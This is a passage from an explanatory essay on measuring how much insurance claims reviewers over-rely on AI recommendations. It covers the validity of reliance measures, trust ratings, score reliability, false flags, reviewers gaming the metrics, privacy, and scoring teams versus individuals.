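The study would take about 5,300 hours of reviewers' time, or roughly three people working for a year. For many insurers, it would make more sense to hide some recommendations and measure influence directly. The study is worth doing only if many organisations can use the score or one large insurer will use it for years.

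### How well have researchers validated existing measures?

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that research on whether measures of appropriate reliance are valid across different fields remains limited. The experiments also defined overreliance differently, so two researchers could watch the same person and report different amounts of it. Ten experiments counted any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer's group, which leaves out cases where the person had already made the same mistake. Two followed Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who classify whether technology's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful.

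Some experiments offer a kind of validation, because the measures moved in the expected direction when researchers tried to change people's behaviour. Techniques that make people think before accepting advice, for example, generally improved measured reliance. But Raees and Papangelis point out that such experiments barely measure how people engage with the technique. A person may rely less on bad advice because she thinks harder, or because the procedure annoys her and she rejects more advice of every kind. The difference matters under Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity, which depends on what causes a score to change.

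The settings make it harder to apply the results to professional reviewers. About 45% of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven of the 22 used a simulated AI system. Validation is even more limited for language models. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the shortage of evidence about overreliance on these models to a lack of valid methods. They propose planting errors and recording whether people verify what they read, which would at least give researchers two different methods to compare.

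Psychology has the same problems. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Can the insurer just ask people how much they trust the system?

A trust questionnaire would take far less work than any of this, and researchers often use one. Five of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a measure of trust in automation, and four included another rating of perceived trust. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with her, or she may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

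Ibrahim and colleagues likewise say that the relationship between trust and reliance isn't linear. Trust affects whether people intend to rely on a system, but people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. The Polish job-centre clerks, for instance, may have accepted the algorithm's results without trusting it. In the Greek experiment, teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague but corrected its harsh marks less than the colleague's.

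These findings make trust a poor substitute for measured influence, but an insurer can't learn from them how strongly the two are related among its own reviewers. It could find out by adding a short questionnaire about trust to the validation study, which it should do before anyone's job depends on the answers. Cronbach and Meehl note that psychologists test the limits of a questionnaire by telling some people to answer truthfully and others to make themselves look good to an employer. Claims reviewers who fill in a form for their manager will try to look good without being told to.

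### How many decisions does a reliable score need?

To estimate how reliable its score is, the insurer can divide each reviewer's decisions into two random halves and calculate a score from each. The correlation between the two scores is the reliability of a score based on half the decisions. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability r changes when the number of decisions increases k times:

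new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If 20 decisions give a reliability of 0.4, 80 decisions give (4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or about 0.73. It would take 120 decisions to reach 0.8 and 270 to reach 0.9. The formula assumes that the extra decisions are as informative as the original ones and that the reviewer hasn't changed. If the extra 60 decisions all come from one afternoon when she is exhausted, they may make the score less representative of her usual work.

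Unreliability also limits the correlation a validation study can find. If the score has a reliability of 0.73 and the influence estimate has a reliability of 0.9, their correlation will be at most about 0.81 on average, even if they measure the same thing. An insurer that found a correlation of 0.5 might therefore improve the score just by basing it on more decisions.

Collecting more decisions won't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. A reviewer with a slow computer will have long response times every week, so her times will be reliable but won't measure how carefully she reads.

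### Does deference stay with a person?

Even a reliable score for March may not describe a reviewer in September, or after she moves from car claims to health claims. But there is some reason to expect lasting differences between people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more likely to overrely on AI. They also report that a person's general disposition to trust affects how much she relies on a system. Airport screeners differ consistently in how well they find projected threats, but that consistency might not extend to how much they defer to a recommendation.

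Other evidence suggests that circumstances matter a lot. Many of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one hidden defect and missed another in the same session, and judges in Virginia used risk scores less over time. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed can't settle the question, because such research mostly measures reliance in one-off interactions and seldom follows people as they or the system changes. Raees and Papangelis suggest comparing the same measures on different tasks in similar groups of people.

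The insurer could measure the AI's influence on each reviewer for car and health claims in March, then again in September. Suppose the March and September results correlate at 0.8 within each type of claim, but the car and health results correlate at only 0.2. Deference would then be stable within each type of claim, but not a general trait of the reviewer. The insurer could use a score from car claims to decide who needs support with car claims, but should measure again when someone moves to health claims.

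A score can be highly stable and still measure the wrong thing. If the insurer halves a reviewer's caseload and she starts to judge claims for herself, a valid score has to change. A score that stays the same is measuring something other than her independence, perhaps her typing speed.

### Who gets flagged?

Suppose 20 of the insurer's 200 reviewers are disengaged, meaning they regularly accept recommendations without reading the files. The insurer flags everyone whose independence score falls below a cut-off. The flag catches 80% of the disengaged reviewers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

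| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Engaged | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

Only 16 of the 34 flagged reviewers (47%) are disengaged, so a manager who accused all 34 would be wrong about 18 of them. Engaged reviewers outnumber disengaged ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags, though the flag sounds quite accurate. If only 2% of reviewers were disengaged, about one flag in seven would be correct.

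The flag is still useful for deciding which reviewers to check. A flagged reviewer is nearly five times as likely to be disengaged as a reviewer chosen at random, and only about 2% of those not flagged are disengaged. The insurer could follow up each flag with a different method, such as giving the reviewer a set of closed claims with and without recommendations.

Calculating the same score again the next month would help less if the same errors repeat, as some would. An expert flagged in June because she reads quickly will still read quickly in July. If the errors in the two months were unrelated, about 13 disengaged reviewers and two engaged ones would be flagged both times, so 88% of the double flags would be right. Repeated errors would lower that share.

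### What reviewers do about being scored

Once reviewers know how the score works, they can raise it without changing how they judge claims. A reviewer who used to accept a recommendation after five seconds can look at her phone until the 30-second minimum has passed. She can open every document without reading any of them. If the insurer wants to see overrides, she can reject recommendations on small claims, where a mistake costs little and claimants are less likely to complain. Reviewers can also warn each other when they spot a planted claim.

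These tactics may leave traces. The insurer could look for an unusual number of decisions just over 30 seconds, or documents that were on the screen for less than a second. It could also check whether overrides have become more frequent but less often right, and whether reviewers are catching a larger share of planted errors but not of the system's own. But reviewers can learn about these checks too, and the insurer could spend a lot of money on an avoidable contest with them.

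Cronbach and Meehl discuss what coaching can reveal about a test. If coaching improves both a pupil's test results and her work in school, the test was measuring something real. If it improves only the test results, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. The insurer can run a similar check by announcing the score to a random half of its teams while still hiding some recommendations in all of them. If the average share of necessary documents opened rises from 60% to 90% in the teams that know about the score, but the system's influence stays at 40 points, the reviewers have only learned to open more documents. If influence fell to 25 points and decisions became more accurate, the announcement would have done some good.

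The insurer also has to look at accuracy because reviewers can game the measured influence too. A reviewer who knows that her employer wants low influence can ignore the recommendations, even if her decisions get worse. Even an accurate independence score is therefore unsafe as the only target.

Fear can distort reviews even when reviewers don't intend to cheat. A reviewer who expects a warning for every missed error may reject recommendations whenever she has the slightest doubt. If the insurer also punishes false overrides, she may send every doubtful claim to a senior assessor or try to get simpler claims. Her figures would improve, but the department would get slower. Honest reviewers might suffer most, since a reviewer who admits she was too busy to read 200 files gives her manager evidence against her that she could have withheld by clicking through them in silence.

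Collecting the data also reduces reviewers' privacy. A log precise enough to show when a reviewer stopped reading will also show when she went to the toilet, and perhaps that she has been slower since she fell ill. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about reusing such data is especially relevant here, because the insurer would have collected it to improve the review of claims, not to manage sickness. Hiding the monitoring would reduce gaming, but staff who discovered it would have good reason to distrust everything else the insurer told them.

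A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers what the software records and that some claims contain planted errors, without saying which. The insurer could record detailed activity on only a random sample of claims, and delete individual records once it has calculated the averages it needs. It should also let a reviewer see her own figures and correct them. The blind reviewer could then explain her single download, and such corrections would help the insurer find faults in the score.

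### Scoring teams or individuals

Many of these difficulties are smaller when the insurer measures a team. In the earlier example, 200 claims gave an estimate of the AI's influence on one reviewer with a margin of error of about nine points. If 25 reviewers each judged that many claims, the margin for their average would be about two points. No individual would face a false accusation, and the insurer would learn what it needs to change caseloads, screens or when reviewers see the recommendation. It could give half the teams more time per claim and see whether the AI's influence fell.

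But a team average can hide a bad reviewer. If one reviewer in a team of ten copies every recommendation and the other nine judge every claim for themselves, the average influence is 10 points, the same as if all ten copied on a tenth of claims. Claimants assigned to the reviewer who copies would get no human judgment at all, even though the team would be rated 90% independent. Managers can also pressure individuals to improve a team's figure, especially if the insurer publishes a league table.

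The evidence an insurer needs should depend on what it plans to do. A team-level estimate, made by randomly hiding the AI's recommendation on some claims, is enough to justify trying a lighter caseload. A moderately reliable individual score could be useful as private feedback, since a reviewer who knows it is wrong about her can ignore it. Before requiring retraining, the insurer should confirm the problem by another method and find out whether the reviewer lacks skill or copies the AI too much. When considering discipline, it should set the score aside and establish what she did on particular claims by reading the files and asking her about them.
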